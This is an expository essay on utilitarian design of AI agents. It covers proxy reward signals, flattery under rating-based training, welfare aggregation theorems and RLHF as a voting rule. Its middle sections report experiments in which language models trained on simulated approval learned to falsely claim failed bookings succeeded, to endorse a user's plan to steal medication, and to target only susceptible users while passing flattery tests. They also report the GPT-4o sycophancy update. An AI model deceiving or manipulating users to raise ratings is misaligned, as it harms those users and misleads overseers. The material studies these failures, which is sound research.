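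A reward can be calculated without asking people at all. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, trained a simulated drone to choose a route for dropping disaster aid. For each square on the map, published equations predicted the deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of the damage. The researchers multiplied the three predictions and rewarded the drone for flying over squares where the product was high. Because no person rates the drone, it can't earn a higher reward through flattery. But the reward still depends on a theory of what matters, in which the cost of damaged property multiplies the value of reaching a place. Many utilitarians would object, since the same sum of money usually matters less to rich people than to poor ones.

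### People who give no feedback

Suppose the care robot is rewarded through a rating screen, and each rating exactly equals the change in the resident's welfare. A has dementia and can't use the screen, so the total leaves out A's 7.2 under KEEP and −3.6 under SHARE. KEEP then scores 0 and SHARE scores 13.5. Leaving A out increases SHARE's lead from 2.7 to 13.5.

Missing ratings also distort averages. If eight residents rate the robot 4 and two rate it 1, the average is 3.4. If the two unhappy residents stop using the rating screen, or die, the average rises to 4 although nobody is better off.

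With chat assistants, the people missing from the feedback are often those the user is talking about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some of them, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Only the user can rate that advice. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who are unconnected with the Jeremy program, point out that current training mostly ignores such effects on other people. This is a large omission for a utilitarian, who has to count the partner's welfare equally with the user's.

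### Harm that comes after the rating

If the robot gives a resident a strong sedative at bedtime, the resident may have a peaceful evening, rate the robot highly, and then fall on the way to the bathroom at four in the morning. If the fall never lowers the robot's reward, the robot can't learn from it, even with a discount factor of 1, which gives future rewards full weight.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how far early ratings can mislead. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the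 difference had fallen to 4 points. The warm versions also lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

A builder who chose between the versions on first-day ratings would therefore have overestimated the appeal of warmth almost threefold. The trial doesn't show that warmth damaged anyone's health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found some evidence of harm over a longer period. It followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is weaker evidence about causes, because nobody assigned the users to their chatbots and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey.

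Ratings do reflect harm that users notice soon enough. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, the share of thumbs-up was well below average where users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and come back to say they regretted it. The share was above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with the assistant's encouragement and acted on them, presumably because most of these users hadn't discovered the mistake.

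### Getting used to bad conditions

Suppose a resident who has lived with untreated pain for ten years describes it as 3 out of 10, and a newcomer with the same condition says 8. A robot that relies on these reports will give the last dose of painkiller to the newcomer.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what has changed in the first resident. If the pain has become less unpleasant, a hedonist should accept the 3. If the resident feels as bad as ever but has forgotten what a painless day is like, and now rates as 3 what they would once have rated 8, the report is wrong, even though the number on the screen is the same as in the first case.

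Desire theories have more difficulty here, because a resident who hasn't been outdoors for years may have stopped wanting to go, and then staying in frustrates no desire. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to limited options *adaptive preferences*. An objective list theorist can say that the resident is still missing something good. But the robot would then need a signal that doesn't depend on the resident's wishes, and somebody would have to decide what goes on the list.

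In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm chatbots slightly less engaging with each session and the cold ones slightly more engaging. The second trend might mean that people had got used to chatbots that were poor company, or that they had come to appreciate chatbots that kept to the point, but the ratings alone don't show which.

### Raising the rating without helping

In the cases so far, the signal is wrong whatever the agent does, but an agent that learns from the signal can also make it wrong. For example, a user's rating might be the sum of how much the agent improved the user's welfare and how much it influenced the user's opinion of the agent.

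rating = welfare + influence

| Action | Welfare | Influence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flatter | −1 | 5 | 4 |

An agent that maximises ratings flatters the user, who ends up 4 units worse off than if the agent had helped. The agent can learn to flatter without understanding flattery or intending harm.

Most people may not be so easy to influence. Suppose flattery works on only 2% of users, and the rest rate it −1. Flattering everybody would then be a terrible policy, with an average rating of −0.9. But if the agent can tell the two groups apart, its best policy is to help the 98% and flatter the 2%:

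| Policy | Average rating | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Help everybody | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Flatter only the susceptible 2% | 3.02 | 2.92 |

The average rating goes up slightly, so a developer watching it would see a small improvement.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this *feedback gaming*, in which the agent exploits a weakness in how people give ratings. It distinguishes this from *feedback tampering*, in which the agent changes the person more deeply, for instance by altering their values, so that their later ratings change too. Tampering is a particular problem for a desire theory. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to the warm chatbots for a month came to want more AI companionship in future. If a machine creates a desire for its own company and then satisfies it, a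 desire theorist needs some reason not to count this as a benefit.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to game feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In most experiments, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process with new conversations. They wrote four kinds of scenario, with about 128,000 different openings.

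In one scenario the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool always fails. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, which they couldn't see for themselves. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario the user describes a harmful habit to a chatbot therapist. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of stealing medication to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, compared it to a temporary loan and advised keeping an eye on the inventory. Such harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

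The researchers then changed most of the therapy users so that they no longer rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their bad habits. Only users whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot still did. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their bad habits and give everyone else appropriate advice, as in the arithmetic above.

The word "gullible" in a profile could have made susceptible users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues. The model learned to tell the two groups apart just as readily when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, the conversations opened identically, and the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the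 others, who gave it no reward for doing so.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but talked more users out of booking. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no change on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A machine's claim to be acting for someone's welfare is therefore weak evidence that it is.

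No real person took part in these experiments, and some of the set-up was artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be, and that a small minority of susceptible users is enough to produce it. They found the same pattern in larger models from another developer, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments do not show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal.

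### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public through an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

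OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The invented numbers from the rating example show how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal measures welfare exactly, so that it gives 3 for helping and −1 for flattering, while user ratings give 3 and 4. Helping scores 3 under any mixture of the two. Flattering scores 2.75 if the primary signal has a weight of 25% and 3.25 if it has a weight of 15%, so this modest change would switch the model from helping to flattering.

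The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and chose to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

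The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. The case is better evidence about the testing, in which users approved of the model despite a fault that some experts had partly noticed.

### Do real users reward flattery?

Studies from 2026 give a more mixed picture than the simulations. Sharma and colleagues asked whether users approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings don't show whether the same users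 would have preferred a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a learned model of human judgement, of the kind developers use as a reward. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice, then used the learned model to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as likely to carry these risks as answers picked at random. So the learned model didn't favour such answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

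Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model different instructions and had 200 people discuss political questions with it. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two others to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave a fourth no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most agreeable one. Yet the participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It averaged 3.7 out of 5 for respect, against 4.5 for the most agreeable version.

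The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, so this doesn't show that people prefer false answers. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone. The two agreeable versions were also rated no higher than the ordinary one in this study. A developer who trained on these ratings would have a reason to avoid bluntness, but no clear reason to make a model more agreeable than the ordinary version, which was already very agreeable.

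It is also unclear how much of a model's flattery comes from training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Most of the flattery was present before the stage in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. That stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A model can evidently pick up flattery by imitating text, before anyone rewards it for approval. These results don't contradict the GPT-4o account, since the three models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers rather than from their own users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But they count against treating every flattering chatbot as a case of proxy failure.

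### Whether utilitarianism is to blame

These systems were trained for approval, usually that of one user in one conversation, and in GPT-4o's case approval was only part of the reward. None of them was calculating a utilitarian score, which counts everyone's welfare, whatever they think of the agent. By that standard, flattery is wrong in the example above, because it scores −1 and the alternative scores 3. A utilitarian can therefore condemn the flattering machine as firmly as anyone else and blame the feedback its builder used to measure welfare. Machines that follow other moral theories also depend on accurate information. For example, a robot with a duty to keep its promises will break them if it misunderstands what it has promised.

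This reply defends the theory, but a machine can act only on the score it has. Maximising also makes measurement errors more harmful. Suppose an assistant can give a hundred responses, and the ratings are accurate for all but one, a piece of flattery whose inflated rating is the highest. An assistant that chose at random would flatter 1% of the time, while one that maximises ratings would flatter every time.

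A better design would treat ratings as evidence about welfare and correct them for the agent's own influence. The correction needn't be perfect. In the example, flattery scores only 1 point higher than help, so subtracting anything more than 1 for influence makes the agent help, even though the true figure is 5. But the builder has to know that flattery is a form of influence before subtracting anything for it. When the booking assistant stopped lying and started discouraging travel, the filter largely missed this new form of influence.

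Builders can also collect feedback later. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode trained on delayed outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Such signals are scarce, and it is hard to tell which of a hundred earlier replies caused a regret. They would reveal some of the harm that appears later, but most of the signals would still come from the user, so the builder would need another way to measure the effects on everyone else.

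## Adding up welfare across people

Even if a builder can measure how each action affects every resident's welfare, the robot still needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns many people's welfare numbers into one number. Jeremy added them up. Addition makes sense only if a unit of welfare is the same size for each person, and neither people's choices nor their ratings can establish that it is.

### Why choices don't supply a common unit

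A person's choices between gambles can reveal how that person's outcomes compare with one another. In the earlier table, A's afternoon is worth 7.2 with the promised dose, 0 on an ordinary untreated day and −3.6 if the robot breaks its promise. If these numbers are right, A should be indifferent between an ordinary afternoon and a gamble with a one-third chance of the dose and a two-thirds chance of a broken promise, because ⅓ × 7.2 − ⅔ × 3.6 = 0. But if we double A's numbers to 14.4 and −7.2, the gamble still averages 0. The doubled numbers predict the same choices, so A's choices can't show which set is correct.

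Choices leave the zero point open too, but that is as harmless as the choice of baseline was. Changing the scale can reverse the decision:

| | KEEP | SHARE |
|---|---|---|
| A's numbers as before | 7.2 | −3.6 + 13.5 = 9.9 |
| A's numbers doubled | 14.4 | −7.2 + 13.5 = 6.3 |

KEEP scores higher whenever one of A's units is worth more than 1.25 of anyone else's. Ratings have the same problem, because one resident may rate a pain 8 when another would rate it 5.

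An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Jeremy's table already contains one, since it gives "very pleasurable" the value 2 for everybody.

Utilitarians can reply that people make such comparisons every day. A nurse with two patients and one free bed judges who is suffering more, and few of us think that judgement is meaningless. The comparison needn't always be precise either. If the break-even point for the dose were 20 instead of 1.25, a rough judgement would be enough. At 1.25 it probably isn't, and a builder who calculates the break-even point will know that.

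### Three ways to set the scale

A builder can rescale each person's numbers so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0. If the only options are KEEP and SHARE, A gives 1 to KEEP, and B, C and D each give 1 to SHARE, which wins by 3 to 1. This is a majority vote, because the rescaling has removed every difference in how much the residents have at stake.

With more options, the choice between any two can depend on the others. Suppose the robot could also switch off the heating in the wing where B, C and D sleep, which would lower the welfare of each by 40.5 and leave A unaffected. The robot has no reason to do this, but adding the option widens the range for B, C and D from 4.5 to 45, so after rescaling each of them gains only 0.1 from sharing. A's stake in the promise is still 1, which outweighs their combined 0.3, so the robot switches to KEEP. *Welfarist Control Design*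 (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two options tie until the cost of a third changes. It warns that this lets people manipulate the result by altering an option that nobody will choose.

Rescaling everyone's numbers to have the same variance across the options has the same weakness. With two options it again amounts to a majority vote, and with the heating on the list it favours KEEP by about 2.4 to 0.7.

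Both methods assume that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is false if A is in agony and B has a headache. A defender could call the methods principles of fairness that give each person an equal say, rather than measurements. A builder could also run each person's scale from their worst possible life to their best, so that it no longer depends on the options being considered. But it would be hard to say what anyone's worst possible life is like, or why everyone's should be equally bad.

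The remaining approach uses a common physical measure. Hall and colleagues consider a grid operator who must sometimes tell owners of solar panels to feed in less power than they could. If the owners have identical rooftop systems and face the same tariff, a lost kilowatt-hour plausibly costs each of them the same, so the operator can add up the losses. If the owners differ in ways the operator can't check, the total number of kilowatt-hours lost may not measure the total harm.

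Governments already use measures of this kind for human lives. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes two. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life year, which values each year of life according to its quality. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the value of a statistical life, which it bases on what people will pay to avoid a risk. The first assumes that a year in a given state of health is worth the same to everybody. The second depends on money, so a poor person may offer little to avoid a risk they dread. Anyone can check a physical measure, but claiming that its unit matters equally to everyone is still an interpersonal comparison. An agent that tries to put rival moral theories on one scale faces a similar problem.

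### What Arrow, Sen and Harsanyi proved

The robot might try to avoid comparisons by collecting only each resident's ranking of the options. Suppose B, C and D are choosing how to spend the evening:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | radio | film | silence |
| C | film | silence | radio |
| D | silence | radio | film |

Radio beats film, film beats silence, and silence beats radio, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each resident's own ranking is consistent.

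The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape trouble either. His theorem concerns rules for ranking three or more options, and no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
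- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports that some critics deny that a group decision procedure needs to satisfy every condition. Independence is an obvious one to question. If A ranks SHARE below ten other options and B ranks it just below KEEP, that is some evidence that A minds SHARE more than B does, but a rule that satisfies independence can't use it. Equal-range scaling does use the rest of the list, which is why the heating could change its result.

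Other critics object that the theorem allows for too little information. Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, concludes that it forces economists to reconsider what information a social decision should use, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising escape is to add information about how people's welfare compares. Amartya Sen had shown earlier that more detail about each person separately isn't enough. Even if the robot has a full numerical scale for every resident, only a dictatorship satisfies the conditions so long as the scales are not comparable. Different kinds of comparison then make different rules possible, as Hall and colleagues set out:

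| What the robot can compare | Example | Rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing across people | – | Dictatorship, or, if independence is relaxed to allow a fixed benchmark, the product of everyone's gains over it |
| Levels of welfare | "A is worse off than B" | Go by the person in a chosen position, such as the worst off |
| Gains and losses | "A loses more than B gains" | Weighted sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Both of the above | Average, adjusted for inequality |

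A sceptic about interpersonal comparisons will reject every row but the first. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, defends a broad version of the traditional claim that escaping Arrow's theorem requires such comparisons, while granting that the claim is false if read narrowly.

If we also require that tiny changes in welfare never overturn a ranking, the conditions behind the table imply that the group ranking depends only on the welfare numbers. Two outcomes that give everybody the same welfare therefore rank equally, even if the robot kept a promise in one and broke it in the other.

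Sen's result permits a weighted sum, but John Harsanyi argued that one is required. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory, that the group's preferences obey it too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Together these assumptions imply that the group ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites this theorem to justify training language models on the average utility of their users.

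Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides whether A gets 1 and B gets 0, or the reverse. Each expects 0.5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 0.5 for both. By Harsanyi's last assumption, the group must be indifferent too. Since the group values the toss at the average of its two results, a guaranteed 0.5 each must be worth that average. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only a weighted sum of people's utilities gives the right result for all of them.

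Critics attack the assumption that the group should obey expected utility theory. Once the coin has landed, one person has everything and the other nothing, and someone who cares about equality may well prefer the guaranteed 0.5 each. Another objection is that utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles. A resident who hates taking risks may have very different utilities from a bolder neighbour whose afternoons feel the same, so a sum of these utilities isn't obviously a sum of welfare. The theorem also doesn't determine whether A's utilities should count once or twice in the sum, and the robot's choice in the dose case depends on that weight.

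### Rules that favour the worse off

When the number of people stays the same, totals and averages give the same ranking, because the robot divides every total by the same number. Other rules can give a different ranking. Under *maximin*, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the robot chooses the action whose worst-off person does best. The lowest number in the dose table is 0 under KEEP and −3.6 under SHARE, so a robot using maximin keeps the promise.

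That calculation uses changes in welfare, but Rawls was concerned with how well off people are. Suppose A's welfare for the afternoon is −10 without treatment, and D's is −20 because of a separate illness. D is the worst off whatever the robot does, at −20 under KEEP and −15.5 under SHARE, so a robot following maximin chooses SHARE and breaks its promise to A. To use this rule, the robot needs to know everyone's level of welfare, which is more information than it needs to compute a sum.

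Maximin also depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person, so the slightest gain to that person outweighs any loss to others who remain better off. Hall and colleagues describe a compromise that mixes the average with the lowest number. In the dose table, the averages are 1.8 for KEEP and 2.475 for SHARE, but KEEP scores higher once the lowest number has a weight of about 16%. A builder therefore needs to give only modest extra weight to the worst-off person for the agent to keep the promise.

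A builder can instead keep the sum but give extra weight to people who are badly off. If A's numbers are multiplied by 1.5, KEEP scores 10.8 and SHARE scores 8.1. Enlarging A's unit uses the same arithmetic, so someone reading the program could not tell whether the builder believed that A's pain was worse than the table shows, or that relieving it mattered more because A was worse off.

Utilitarians suspect that the rest of us also confuse these two beliefs. A sum already favours people in severe pain to some extent, because the same dose does more for them. In the table, A's relief is twice as intense as B's. Anyone who gives A extra weight because A's need seems so much greater may be counting that need twice. But this reply doesn't cover every case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth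 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. These numbers already measure utility, so greater need can't explain a preference for the equal answer, and both answers have the same total. Multiplying the utilities of one user from each half, instead of adding them, gives 4 for the equal answer and 3 for the unequal one.

Rewarding equality directly is riskier. Hall and colleagues point out that the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, scores losses of 3 and 3 as better than losses of 1 and 2, although both people are worse off. The equality agent in the experiments by Tennant and colleagues had the same fault and often settled for mutual defection. Maximin and extra weights avoid this fault because they never rank an outcome above one that is better for everybody.

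### Utility monsters and separate persons

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gets far more utility from each unit of a resource than anyone else does. If one resident got 100 units of relief from every dose and the others got 5, a robot that maximised total relief would give that resident all the painkillers in the building. Nozick thought it absurd that everyone else should have to sacrifice themselves to such a being.

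Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a being whose life goes a million times better than ours, so our reaction to it is weak evidence. Real people also gain less from each further dose, so spreading the doses usually produces more total welfare. Other rules can also give everything to one person. Under maximin, a resident who is always the worst off would get every dose, even if each one added only 0.01 to their welfare. Some writers think that digital minds could one day be real utility monsters, if somebody designed them to turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people can.

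A care robot is more likely to face false utility monsters, people who only claim to suffer exceptionally, than real ones. If residents learn that the robot gives the dose to whoever reports the most pain, they have a reason to exaggerate, and the robot cannot tell exaggeration from exceptional suffering. Scaling everyone's reports to the same range would stop both real and false monsters, but only by ignoring differences in how much people suffer.

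A related objection is that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. In the earlier stretching exercise, a resident bore 2 units of pain for 10 units of later relief. Hardly anyone objects to this, because the same person suffers and benefits. If one resident bore the pain and another got the relief, the sum would be the same, but the first resident would get nothing in return.

One version of this objection is that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for value. In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that crude forms of utilitarianism do this, but proposes a "token-pluralistic" form that values each person's welfare separately. *Desiring Each Good* (2010) likewise argues that someone who judges acts by their results can want each person's good for its own sake and needn't regard people as interchangeable. A robot built on this view might treat A's suffering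 as a loss that B's relief does not replace, but it would still choose SHARE and A would go uncompensated. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, objects that existing versions of the objection are too easy to answer because they target parts of the theory that a utilitarian can amend. Whether A has a right that forbids the trade is a separate question.

### When the number of people changes

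Total welfare and average welfare can rank outcomes differently when an action affects how many people there are. Ten people at a welfare of 8 have a total of 80, and thirty people at 3 have a total of 90, so the larger group has the higher total but the lower average.

Each rule has unpleasant implications. If a larger total is always better, then for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Philosophers call this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Under the average rule, adding thirty people at 3 to the ten at 8 lowers the average to 4.25, while adding one person in torment at −20 lowers it only to about 5.5. Choosing between these options, a robot that maximised the average would add the tormented person instead of the thirty whose lives are worth living.

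The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that better formulas won't remove the difficulty. Eckersley presents several of the results, and the simplest rests on four conditions, each of which sounds reasonable. With illustrative numbers, they are:

1. Making ten people better off, from 8 to 9, and adding other people whose lives are worth living, at 1, does not make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at 1.5 as for ten to be at 9 and the rest at 1.
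3. It is better for everyone to be at 2 than for the same number of people to be at 1.5.
4. Ten people at 8 are at least as good as any number of people at 2.

The first condition implies that the mixed population is at least as good as the original ten. The second implies that everyone at 1.5 is at least as good as the mixed population, and the third that everyone at 2 is better still. So a large population at 2 is better than ten people at 8, which contradicts the fourth condition. Every complete ranking of populations therefore breaks at least one condition. Ranking by total welfare breaks the fourth, since 41 people at 2 have a total of 82, while ten people at 8 have a total of 80. Ranking by average welfare breaks the first once the added group has two members.

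Eckersley worries much less about Arrow's theorem, because an AI system may be able to compare people's welfare. The contradiction here remains even if the robot knows everyone's welfare exactly. Eckersley concludes that software making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as allocating medical care, should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense and should instead be uncertain about some comparisons. One design leaves certain pairs of outcomes unranked, in which case at least two comparisons in the circle must be uncertain. Another gives each ranking a probability. Since every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, so at least one condition has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a circle of n conditions, the figure is 1/n.

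Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion because they think our intuitions about enormous numbers are poor. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a machine while people disagree about it so widely. An uncertain machine still has to do something, however. It can wait, choose at random or ask a person, though a human supervisor who ranks the same populations will face the same contradiction. Eckersley admits that none of these options is ideal.

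One could also fairly object that a robot handing out painkillers to four residents never decides who will exist. Eckersley answers that bureaucracies and decision-support systems already face small versions of the conflict. This answer is convincing for software that affects fertility or length of life across a health service, but much less convincing for a robot deciding on a dose of painkillers.

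### Preference training as a voting rule

Developers of language models aggregate people's preferences whenever they train a model on them, often without choosing an aggregation rule. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they fit a *reward model*, the kind of learned model of human judgement described earlier, to people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

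Suppose two users prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 point each, and a third prefers Y by 5. The total favours Y by 5 to 2, but the training data contain only two votes for X and one for Y, so they don't show that the third user cares more.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their *Borda count*, provided there are enough comparisons and the model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other candidates. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. A well-fitted reward model produces this ranking because it must predict each answer's overall win rate correctly, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

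With only X and Y, the Borda count is a majority vote. Further answers can change the winner. Suppose there is also an answer Z, which the first two users rank last and the third user ranks between Y and X, and then a paraphrase of Z that everyone ranks just below it:

| Candidates | Points for X | Points for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 2 | 1 | X |
| X, Y, Z | 4 | 4 | tie |
| X, Y, Z and its paraphrase | 6 | 7 | Y |

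Y wins because two copies of an answer that nobody likes best give more weight to the third user's dislike of X. The result happens to agree with the total, but it depends on how many paraphrases the language model produced. Halpern and colleagues regard such near-copies as a particular problem for language models, which often word the same answer in many ways. They also describe a weighting scheme that reduces the influence of large groups of similar answers, but it requires a definition of similarity.

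Voters can also gain by lying. If one of the two supporters of X falsely ranks Y last among the four answers, Y drops to 5 points and X wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who label training data have the same incentive.

The rule can seriously harm a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students may never learn how to pay for college.

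Aouad and colleagues give a numerical version in which 70% of users prefer one option by 1 point and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a much larger amount. If that amount is 100 points, the first option is worth 29.3 points less than the alternative on average, yet it still wins about 51% of comparisons, and standard training selects it. Aouad and colleagues also show that, under some simplifying assumptions about the data, training gives less weight to users whose choices are more predictable, so those with the firmest preferences count least.

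Their remedy, the sign estimator, finds which option has the higher average utility if individual tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation based on real users, where this assumption did not have to hold, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help the 30% in the example, where tastes are far from symmetrical, because it also follows the majority when comparing two options.

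### How much welfare the comparisons lose

No method can completely solve the problem using comparisons that record only which answer a person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot always show which answer has the higher average utility. To measure how much utility a method could lose, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define its *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible.

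Gölz and colleagues assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose with some randomness. The probability that a user picks answer a over answer b is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

where u is the user's utility and β sets how reliably choices follow it. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

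which is close to β/2 when β is large. Standard training has a distortion of at most the square of this number, provided that it can move the language model as far as it likes from where it started.

| β | Chance of picking a perfect answer over a worthless one | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
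| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee is worse when people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices show how strongly people feel. Users will often pick the answer they like less if their preference is slight, but rarely if it is strong. If everyone always picked their favourite, a mild preference would look identical to a strong one.

The proof of the lower limit uses an example in which a small minority has a lot at stake. With β at 5, suppose about 9% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.04. The special answer is worth about 0.092 on average, two and a half times the average of about 0.036 for each of the others. But the minority almost always votes for the special answer and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than for it, so the votes cancel out and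 every comparison comes out at 50–50. A method can then only guess which of the many answers is special.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that under such a limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. If the limit rules out the answer that featured in most of the comparisons, the model has to choose among answers whose scores rest on very little direct evidence. For some ways of selecting the pairs, the distortion has no upper bound. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, does as well as any method can, with or without the limit on training. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than assigning scores.

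These are worst cases, and the losses from ordinary disagreements may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss directly, using people's ratings of four coffees and training on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A new method that can give different groups different answers reduced this to 1.08. Choosing coffee has lower stakes than decisions about education or health. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that some users can be better off under standard training than under the policy with the highest average utility, at the expense of the rest.

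Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how preferences are distributed across the population. A developer could then maximise total welfare, favour the worst off or use some other rule. The time people take to choose may also show how strong their preferences are.

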